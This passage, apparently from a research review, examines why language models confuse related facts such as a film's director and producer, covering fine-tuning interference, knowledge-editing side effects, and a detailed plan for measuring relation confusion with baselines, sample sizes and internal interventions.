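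To separate these explanations, one experiment used invented places, each assigned to a random country. Some had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned sets of 1,000 to a million of these facts perfectly. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 points with random identifiers, however many facts the model learned.

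The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each realistic name with tokens from identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's last-layer vectors for the new names were to those for real cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind.

| New names | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
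|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The answers mattered much less than the names. After a million new facts, realistic names caused a loss of 38 to 41 points and identifiers caused a loss of about 4 points, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

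This is good evidence against a simple answering habit as the cause of the forgetting, because the identifiers were just as unfamiliar as the invented names. The evidence against limited capacity as a cause is weaker. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million answers contain less than 8 million bits, which is little for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Limited capacity evidently did not cause this forgetting, but it could still matter in a model with less spare capacity.

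Unlike the overlap explanation, another possibility is that the model could lose accuracy without any interference between individual stored facts. The form of a place name often hints at its country, and the model may have used such hints to answer some of the held-out questions. Training on realistic names with random countries would teach it to ignore these hints, whereas training on random identifiers would not, because they contain none.

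### How one update changes another answer

Kaplan and colleagues explain the role of overlap with an associative memory that adds up its stored facts. Suppose the model learns a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_{\text{new}}^{\top},$$

where $u_a$ is the vector for the right answer and $\bar u$ is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step therefore favours the right answer over whatever the model would otherwise have said. It is called a *rank-one update* because it is the product of just two vectors.

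The same change affects every other key that overlaps with the new one. For an old fact with key $k_{\text{old}}$, the score of any answer $y$ changes by

$$\Delta s_y = \eta\,u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\,\times\,(k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}).$$

The part before the multiplication sign does not depend on the old fact. The key overlap determines how much of the change reaches it.

Suppose all keys have length 1, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score by 6 points relative to Italy's for questions about Bergadena. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.5, Greece's score also rises by 3 points relative to Italy's for questions about Milan. The model will still place Milan in Italy if Italy originally led by 4 points, but will place it in Greece if Italy led by only 2.

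When the model learns many facts, their effects on Milan partly cancel because they favour different countries. What remains grows with the square root of

$$S=\sum_j (k_j\cdot k_{\text{old}})^2,$$

the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and each new key $k_j$. With some simplifying assumptions, the chance of forgetting is

$$\Pr(\text{forget})\approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

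where $m$ is the old fact's margin, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A fact is safer if its margin is large and less safe if there are many new facts with overlapping keys. Doubling every overlap has the same effect as learning four times as many facts.

However, the similarities in the table cannot be the overlaps in this formula. If they were, $S$ would be at least 200,000 for a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, but at most 10,000 for 10,000 realistic names. The formula would then predict more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the realistic names. Last-layer vectors probably share a large component that plays no part in looking up facts. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured keys inside the MLPs of Qwen2.5 7B and found an average similarity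 of only about 0.04 between keys for different subjects.

The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed, but in the experiment the middle-layer vectors for held-out places moved by an average cosine distance of about 0.11 when the model learned realistic names, compared with 0.05 for identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a qualitative account, and it is better read as a reason to expect overlap to matter than as a way to calculate how much.

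### Keeping the old answers

*Self-distillation* reduced the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained it on both known and unknown facts, but penalised it whenever its probabilities moved away from those of the copy:

$$\text{loss}=\text{loss}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D(\text{copy}\,\|\,\text{model}),$$

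where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts. Methods that restricted changes to the weights instead left held-out accuracy at only 80 to 83 per cent.

In the experiment with 10,000 realistic names, matching the copy on its 76 most likely tokens was enough to reduce the loss to about 3 points, while matching it on 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10. Limiting the loss therefore requires preserving the balance between plausible answers, which also determines the margin.

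Self-distillation also helped with ordinary instruction data. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak without it and 1.7 points with it, although the test had only 229 questions.

These experiments varied how similar the subjects were, but each invented place had only one fact, and all the facts used the same relation. They therefore don't show whether learning who directed *Blade Runner* could make a model forget who produced it. Kaplan and colleagues also counted the facts that the model lost but didn't report how many of its wrong answers came from the subject's other facts.

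### When the subject loses influence

Fine-tuning can cause mistakes even if every fact it uses appeared in the original training data. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B on either the better-known or the less well-known half of a set of questions. Models trained on the better-known half had about 6 per cent higher accuracy on PopQA, and 4 to 7 per cent higher accuracy on two other benchmarks.

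They suggest that a model has two ways to answer a question such as "What is this person's occupation?" It can recall what it knows about the person, or give a common occupation, such as actor. If it barely knows the facts in its fine-tuning data, training may strengthen the second approach. The model then relies more on the relation and less on the subject, even for people whose occupations it has stored.

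Ghosal and colleagues proved that this can happen in a one-layer transformer. They define a fact's *salience* as how strongly the subject alone supports the right answer. In their construction, the model answers incorrectly when

$$\text{attention to the subject}\le\frac{c}{\text{salience}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is 1, a fact with a salience of 10 is safe until attention to the subject falls to 10 per cent, but a fact with a salience of 2 fails at 50 per cent. Salience rises as a fact appears more often in the original training data, so common facts are safer.

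The resulting mistakes would be frequent answers of the right type, not relation confusion, because the model is neglecting the subject.

### Changing one fact about a subject

Model editing can produce the opposite imbalance, in which the subject overrides the relation. Editing methods try to replace a single fact without retraining the whole model. ROME, an influential method from 2022, changes an MLP's weights so that the key computed at the subject's last token returns a new value. MEMIT extends the method to many facts and several layers. When the subject comes first in the sentence, its key is the same whatever question follows, so the edit can affect the answer to any question about that subject.

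Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured this in GPT-J using 1,683 facts, which they edited one at a time. For example, after editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, they checked whether it still gave the tower's real colour a higher probability than "New York". They also asked where the Louvre was, to see whether the edit had affected similar subjects. The table shows how often the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one.

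| Editing method | Other relations, same subject | Same relation, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 82.4% |
| ROME | 11.9% | 79.5% |
| MEMIT | 17.4% | 82.5% |
| PMET | 27.7% | 81.5% |

The edits hardly affected similar subjects, but they severely disrupted the edited subject's other facts. With ROME, the edited answer had an average probability of 48 per cent on questions about the subject's other relations, compared with 3 per cent for the true answer. This is a form of relation confusion, because the model answers a question about one relation, such as colour, with the answer it was just taught for another, such as "New York".

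However, an edited fact is much stronger than an ordinary one. ROME raised the new answer's average probability on the edited question to 99 per cent. Before editing, GPT-J gave an average probability of only 9 per cent to the true answers to questions about the subject's other relations. The edited fact could therefore override the others because it is so much stronger, much as a frequently mentioned fact may override a rare one.

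Wang and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention. After an edit, some heads attended too strongly to the subject, and the largest increases in attention correlated with higher probabilities for the edited answer (0.53). Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers reduced that answer's probability by more than half. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) similarly suggests that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the new answer that bypasses the relation. In its example, editing Lionel Messi's citizenship also changes what the model says about his family.

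Learning new facts can also damage similar old ones about popular entities. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) tested 120 edits to facts about well-known entities. It used a test from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) that excludes facts that should change as a result of the edit, such as a person's aunts and uncles, who might change if the edit gives that person a new mother. On the remaining facts, Llama-2 7B scored 0.53 after editing with ROME and 0.41 with MEMIT, compared with 0.86 when the new fact was put in the prompt and the weights were left unchanged. In the older GPT-2 XL, the prompt method scored 0.39, about the same as MEMIT. The experiment did not include obscure entities, so it cannot show whether popularity makes the damage worse.

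### Do similar relations suffer more?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, tested whether an edit does more harm to similar relations. They divided a subject's other facts into three levels by how similar their relations were in meaning to the edited one. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B preserved these facts.

| Method | Least similar | Intermediate | Most similar |
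|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 81.1% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| MEND | 71.5% | 63.4% | 54.7% |
| ROME | 56.8% | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| MEMIT | 64.6% | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1% | 59.2% | 67.8% |

Fine-tuning on the new fact did the most damage to similar relations, as did MEND, which uses a second network to adjust the fine-tuning update. ROME showed a smaller decline, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit did the most damage at the intermediate level. This may be because fine-tuning and MEND can change how the model processes both the subject and the relation, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit mainly change the value that the subject's key returns.

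The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to relation confusion, because fine-tuning is closest to ordinary learning. But similarity may not be the only difference between the levels that affects the results, since facts about countries may respond differently to editing from facts about people. The examples for the most similar level are a country's capital and head of state, while those for the other levels include a person's children, awards and place of birth. The test also measures whether the old answer survives, not whether the edited answer replaces it.

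Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage with a method that first separates the part of the subject's vector related to the edited fact from the rest. In Llama 3, it preserved 72 per cent of the facts most similar to the edited one. Some of the damage therefore comes from how existing methods make the edit rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the facts.

Editing one fact in a language model can damage its other correct answers to the same question. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) found this for relations with several objects. By analogy, editing a model to replace one of the screenwriters of *Blade Runner* could make it worse at naming the other.

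### Making several changes to one subject

If two facts about a subject have the same key, learning the second can overwrite the first. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. The researchers made a series of edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2 7B, and checked how well the first edit survived. With the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and PMET, it survived much less well when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. In GPT-J, the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1.

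These methods take the key from the subject alone, so the keys are more similar than they would be if they also reflected the relation. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a memory has almost no information about the relation. It doesn't measure how similar the keys are in ordinary recall.

Facts can share a key if the model stores them together. MEMIT-Merge does this by searching for one value vector from which later layers can extract the right answer for each relation. When Liu and colleagues edited several facts about each subject in Llama 3.1 8B and then requested them with instructions, MEMIT succeeded 36 per cent of the time and MEMIT-Merge 75 per cent.

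But the shared vector tolerated less noise. In Qwen2.5 7B, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the value vector and measured how much it tolerated before accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The average limit was 92.9 for a vector holding one edited fact and 23.3 for a vector holding several. Rewording a prompt as a question or an instruction shifted the vector by an average of 26.1, enough to make recall from a shared vector fail, even though the keys for different wordings of the same fact had a similarity of about 0.9. A revised method that reduced the shift and increased the tolerance raised success in Llama from 75 to 87 per cent.

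The interference hypothesis would predict this loss of tolerance for a subject with many facts. But an editing algorithm produced these vectors, and the revised method shows that better ones exist. Ordinary training shows a model many wordings of common facts, which could give it more tolerance than an edit based on a single wording.

### Damage to a whole structure

An edit can also disturb relations between many subjects at once. For *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 invented entities arranged in three separate circles. Each circle had eight relations, such as "two places clockwise". The model learned 94 to 99 per cent of the facts, and its internal vectors formed rings that matched the circles.

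Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to correct facts that the model had got wrong. These corrections lowered overall accuracy by an average of about 22 points. The fall was nearly the same for relations in the edited circle and in the other two, so it did not depend on how similar the relations were. The edits had distorted the rings, an effect the researchers call *representation shattering*.

They measured the distortion by calculating the distance between every pair of entities before and after an edit. If $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the two tables of distances, the distortion is

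$$R=\frac{\|D_1-D_0\|}{\|D_0\|},$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 0 means that no distance changed. When they deliberately replaced a correct answer with one a single place away, the average distortion was about 1.8, but for an answer four places away it was about 28. Across the corrective edits, greater distortion went with a greater loss of accuracy.

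The effect may be unusually strong in such a small model, because all its facts depend on a few regular structures. Edits to GPT-J barely changed its answers about similar subjects. But Nishi and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in Llama 3 8B when they used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more distorted the ring formed by the months became, and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. Facts about films and their crews form a less regular pattern, so editing a fact about one film may disrupt less.

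## How could relation confusion be measured properly?

To measure relation confusion, researchers would have to ask a model about two relations of the same subject, such as a film's producer and its director, and count how often it answers one question with the answer to the other. They would also have to find out how often the model would have given that answer without confusing the two relations. No published study appears to have done all this for both popular and obscure subjects, but most of the steps have precedents.

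### Choosing the questions

The two relations need the same type of answer, because otherwise a model can tell the answers apart by type alone. Suitable pairs include a film's director and producer, a person's places of birth and death, and a person's mother and father. Researchers would check both correct answers for each entity and leave out any entity for which one answer fits both relations, such as a film whose director also produced it.

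The check has to cover every correct object, not just the one in the dataset. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a question about G20 membership, where Germany can end up among the options counted as wrong if the listed answer is Italy. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoided this by listing all the valid objects they could find, for example both physics and cosmology as Stephen Hawking's field of work.

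The answers should also be hard to guess and well defined. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) applied both criteria to 24 relations and kept only four: a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label, a book's author and a person's spouse. No two of these share both a subject type and an answer type, so a test of relation confusion would need other relations.

Ambiguous names cause a different kind of error. A model that names Denis Villeneuve as the director of *Blade Runner* may be giving the right answer for the 2017 sequel. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that small models asked for clarification far more often on PopQA than on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and that automatic scoring marked these responses as wrong. A better test would specify "the 1982 film *Blade Runner*" and count requests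 for clarification separately. Rohweder and colleagues point out that different models can take the same name to mean different things, so researchers should check this for each model.

### Recording popularity and frequency

Researchers could group the subjects by their Wikipedia page views alone, instead of averaging them with the object's, as *Information Anxiety* did. They should also record how often each of the two facts appears in the training text. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of uneven coverage for an effect of popularity.

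How often an entity appears in Wikidata is a poor substitute for how often it appears in training data. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), the correlation between the two counts was only 0.29 for Dolma, a large public training corpus. Better tools exist for models with public training data. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with about 400 million entity mentions already identified, along with models trained on it. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, then trained several models on the same text.

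Oji and colleagues' experiment suggests that counting only sentences that name both a fact's subject and its object misses some of the text a model learns from. They continued training a small English model on Persian text, either in full or with selected facts removed, then tested it in Persian with five options per question. With the full text, the model answered 46.6 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 40.0 per cent when they removed every sentence that named both the subject and the object, and further, to 32.4 per cent, when they removed every sentence that named the subject. The model had probably learned some facts from passages that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another. Counting by paragraph or document would capture more of these passages, but would also include more that don't mention the relation.

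The name used in the question also matters, because a famous person could be hard to identify from a rarely used birth name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separately counts how often an entity appears under any name and how often it appears under the name in the question.

With these counts, researchers could compare popular and obscure films whose directors appear, for example, twice as often as their producers. If models no longer confused the two roles more often for the popular films, uneven coverage would probably explain the original difference.

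### Separating recall from guessing

A model can confuse a fact with a related one only if it has learned the related one. To test whether a model confuses the producer of *Blade Runner* with its director, researchers could check that it knows who directed the film by asking in several different ways. They should ask about the producer in a separate conversation, because a prompt that already contains "Ridley Scott" could make the model more likely to repeat the name.

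Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used a similar check on GPT-2 XL and two Llama-2 models. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of a question. A study of relation confusion could require the answer to be the top prediction.

Consistent answers can still be guesses. A model may say that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it has learned this, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues therefore looked for clues that could produce the answer without knowledge of the subject:

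- **Shared words.** The answer appears in the subject's name.
- **The person's name.** The model gives the same answer when asked where the name is common.
- **The wording.** The model gives the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly and that earlier studies had used to investigate recall, and found that 510 were likely to depend on such clues.

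The same checks apply to wrong answers. Suppose a model says that Marie Curie was born in Paris. If it also tends to complete "She was born in" with "Paris", the mistake may have nothing to do with Curie's time there. But Saynova and colleagues also tested invented people and found a case that none of the checks detected. GPT-2 XL confidently connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because it confused her with Arthur Schopenhauer.

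Researchers should also test whether the model has stored the fact they are asking for. If it names Michael Deeley as the producer of *Blade Runner* under some wordings and Ridley Scott under others, it has stored the right answer but sometimes fails to give it. If it never names Deeley, Scott may be its best guess among people connected with the film. Both cases are relation confusion, but only the first suggests that one stored fact interferes with recall of another.

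### What to count

The most direct measure is the *confusion rate*, the share of all questions to which the model gives a competing answer:

$$\text{confusion rate}=\frac{\text{competing answers given}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

Dividing the number of relation confusions by the total number of answers shows how often a user would encounter the problem. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead gives confusion's share of the model's errors. That share can rise simply because other errors become less common, so a study should report both measures.

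A *confusion matrix* shows which relations the model mixes up. Each row is the relation the question asks about, and each column is the relation for which the model's answer would be correct. The numbers in this example are invented and show answers per 100 questions.

| Question about | Director | Producer | Screenwriter | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | **90** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Producer | 15 | **50** | 5 | 30 |
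| Screenwriter | 12 | 3 | **55** | 30 |

Here, the model often gives the director when asked for the producer, but rarely the reverse. Overlap between the two keys is the same in both directions, so it could not explain this difference alone. A more likely explanation is that the model has learned the director better. As a small precedent, *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) tested whether models could identify relations between words, such as opposites or wholes and their parts, and sorted some of the wrong answers by the relation the model chose instead.

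The margin can reveal competition even when the model answers correctly. For a right answer $a$ and a competing answer $c$ to question $q$, it is

$$\text{margin}=\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(c\mid q).$$

If the model gives "Michael Deeley" a probability of 0.3 and "Ridley Scott" 0.2, the margin is $\ln(0.3/0.2)$, or about 0.41. A margin near zero means that a small change in wording could produce the wrong answer. Rohweder and colleagues recommend scoring complete answers, because a first token such as "Michael" could begin many names. Longer names tend to have lower probabilities, so Oji and colleagues adjusted the scores for length.

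Using probabilities also avoids the randomness of sampled answers. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this reduces the variance of a model's average score by two thirds. For models that reason before answering, or whose developers do not release probabilities, Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the scores. He advises against lowering the model's temperature setting to reduce randomness, since this can change the behaviour being measured.

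### Setting a baseline

Some competing answers would appear even if the model knew nothing about the subject. To estimate how many, researchers could replace *Blade Runner* with a film of similar age, genre and popularity that has no connection with Ridley Scott, and ask who produced it. If the model names Scott for 4 per cent of *Blade Runner* questions and 1 per cent of questions about such films, the difference of 3 percentage points depends on *Blade Runner*. Using several matched films for each subject would make the estimate more reliable.

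The baseline matters most when there are few possible answers. Oji and colleagues' questions about continents had only six different correct answers, and those about religions had eight. A model that named a continent at random would often give a competing answer.

Theoretical chance is not a safe baseline either. Random guessing among five options would get about 20 per cent of the Persian questions right, but Oji and colleagues' English model did better even before its Persian training. It scored 26.0 per cent when the wrong options were similar to the right one, and 31.4 per cent when they were drawn at random from other questions about the same relation. After Persian training that left out sentences about the subjects, the scores were 32.4 and 42.4 per cent. Easy wrong options can therefore make a model look much more knowledgeable than it is.

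The level also varied by relation. The model without Persian training scored 36 per cent on questions about the language of a work or name, compared with 26.0 per cent overall. Scores on questions about places of death stayed near or below the overall level for every model, including the one trained on the full Persian text. Each relation had only 25 facts, so a single answer changes its score by four points and the individual figures are rough. But a baseline averaged over all relations could hide confusion in one relation and exaggerate it in another.

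### A worked example

Suppose researchers ask a model about popular and obscure films and get the following results per 1,000 questions. All the numbers are invented.

| | Popular films | Obscure films |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 800 |
| Competing answers given | 40 | 20 |
| Confusion rate | 4% | 2% |
| Confusion's share of errors | 20% | 2.5% |
| Competing answer given for matched films | 0.5% | 0.5% |
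| Questions with a known competing fact | 800 | 200 |
| Confusion rate when the competing fact is known | 5% | 10% |

The last row assumes that the model knew the competing fact in every case of confusion. It also doesn't subtract the baseline, but doing so would not change which group has the higher rate.

The model makes far fewer mistakes about popular films, but confusion's share of those mistakes is eight times as large. Most of that increase comes from the drop in other errors, since the confusion rate only doubles. When the model knows the competing fact, it is less likely to confuse the two relations for a popular film. It still confuses relations more often for popular films overall because it knows many more competing facts.

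Reporting only the share of errors would make popularity look very harmful, while reporting only the last row would suggest that popularity protects against confusion. The last row is the closest test of the interference hypothesis, because it compares films for which confusion was possible. But obscure films with a known director may be unusual, for example because the director is famous and the model recalls the name easily. Comparing films with similar counts for both facts would help rule this out.

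Cheang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they sorted errors by whether each error depended on the subject, but they did not identify relation confusion.

### How many questions?

If confusion is rare, a small study could easily miss a real difference. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of questions needed in each group:

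$$n=\frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two confusion rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The value 0.842 gives 80 per cent *power*, which means that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 4 and 2 per cent,

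$$n=\frac{(0.473+0.203)^2}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}140.$$

Telling 3 per cent from 2 per cent would take about 3,830 questions per group. These totals are what must remain after any exclusions. If the model can produce the competing fact for only a fifth of obscure films, researchers would need to start with about 5,700 questions about such films to keep 1,140. That would be difficult with PopQA, which has only about 14,000 questions across all its relations and levels of popularity.

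The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same film are not. If a model mixes up the director and the producer of *Blade Runner* in one direction or under one wording, it may well do so in others. Four such questions provide less evidence than questions about four different films. The usual correction, set out in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, is to multiply the sample size by the *design effect*:

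$$1+\rho(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of questions per subject and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same subject. With four questions per film and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6. Each group would then need about 1,830 questions on 460 films. Nobody has measured this correlation for relation confusion, so researchers would have to estimate it in a pilot study.

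The analysis also has to group questions about the same subject. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if all questions were independent. A standard method is to resample whole subjects, with all their questions, and see how much the result changes. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this and for calculating sample sizes. Films by the same director may also need to be grouped, because "Ridley Scott", for example, is the competing answer for every film he directed.

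If researchers test 20 pairs of relations with no real difference between popular and obscure subjects, one on average will pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Chandrahas's software can correct for this. Researchers should also test several models, because in *Beyond Questions* popularity strongly affected how much GPT-5.4 recalled but had little effect on Llama 4 Scout's recall.

### Tracing the errors inside the model

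Counting answers can show that confusion happens, but not why. To find out why, researchers would need a model whose internal states they can change and a set of errors it made without their interference.

One test would check whether the model represented the wrong relation. Suppose it names Ridley Scott as the producer of *Blade Runner*. Researchers could copy the last token's vector from a run where the model correctly named another film's producer into the failed run. They would do this in the middle layers, where Agarwal found that the vector carries the relation but not yet the answer. If the output changes to Michael Deeley, the correct answer, the original run may have represented the relation wrongly or too weakly. If it remains Scott, the problem is probably in how the model retrieves or selects the answer. If it changes to the other film's producer, the copied vector already contained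 an answer, and the test should use an earlier layer.

The test needs controls to show that any improvement comes from the relation. Copying a run's own vector back into it should change nothing, and in Agarwal's experiments it left at least 99.2 per cent of answers unchanged. Neither random vectors nor a vector from a question about a screenwriter should repair the error.

Another test is to use direct logit attribution to find attention heads that raise Scott's score more than Deeley's. Researchers could then replace those heads' outputs with their averages over many prompts and see whether the model names Deeley. They should choose the heads using one set of errors, test them on another, and compare the result with doing the same to an equal number of random heads. If the model still gives the wrong answer, the heads may still have contributed to the error, since other components can take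 over their role.

A successful repair must also leave other facts intact. An intervention that suppressed "Ridley Scott" would correct the answer about the producer but spoil the answer about the director. *RAVEL* has a score for each effect. *Cause* is how often an intervention changes the intended attribute, and *Iso* is how often the entity's other attributes stay the same. For relation confusion, *Cause* would be the share of confused answers that the intervention corrects, and *Iso* would be the share of correct answers about the same film that it preserves. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) used this approach to look for a part of a city's vector that controls its language but not its country, continent, time zone, latitude or longitude.

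Researchers should analyse confused answers separately from guesses. Using a form of activation patching on GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues found that the MLPs at the subject's last token had a clear effect in the middle layers when the model recalled a fact, but not when it guessed or relied on a clue such as a name. The effect also appeared in the average over an equal mix of all three cases, even though two thirds of the examples did not involve recall. An average over all wrong answers could similarly hide differences between confused answers and guesses.

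### A controlled training experiment

In real text, subjects that are more popular also have more facts, more mentions and less even coverage. Researchers could separate these factors by training models on invented films. In the design below, every object is an invented person's name, and each name is equally likely to be the answer for any relation, so the model cannot choose the right answer just by picking a name that is typical of producers.

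| Condition | Facts per film | Mentions per fact | Total mentions | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 100 | 400 | Different |
| More facts | 16 | 100 | 1,600 | Different |
| More mentions | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | Different |
| Similar relations | 4 | 100 | 400 | Similar |
| Uneven mentions | 4 | 310 for one, 30 for each of the others | 400 | Different |

The second and third conditions have the same total number of mentions, so comparing them would show whether having more facts matters apart from popularity. If additional facts interfere with recall, confusion should be more common in the second condition than in the reference condition. If overlapping keys cause the confusion, it should be more common with similar relations. If frequent facts keep the model from recalling rare ones, the uneven condition should produce many errors in which the model gives the answer that appeared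 310 times.

Researchers could vary how similar two relations are by changing the sentences that express them, then check that this worked by measuring the overlap between the model's vectors for the two questions. Each model should learn films from all five conditions, so that the films compete for the same weights, and several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance. Testing the models during training would also help. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted how often each country had appeared in a model's training data by each saved stage of training, and varied the frequency of entities in both artificial and natural data.

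An experiment with real films could remove text instead of adding it. If mentions of a film's director make its producer harder to recall, removing many of them should improve answers about the producer. Oji and colleagues' study provides a useful control. Removing random sentences that contained none of the test facts' subjects or objects left the model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.2 per cent, although this removed nearly as much text as deleting every sentence about the subjects. The main difficulty is that the same passage often names both the director and the producer. Removing it could also make the producer harder to recall, so researchers would have to delete only the director's name or choose passages that do not mention the producer.
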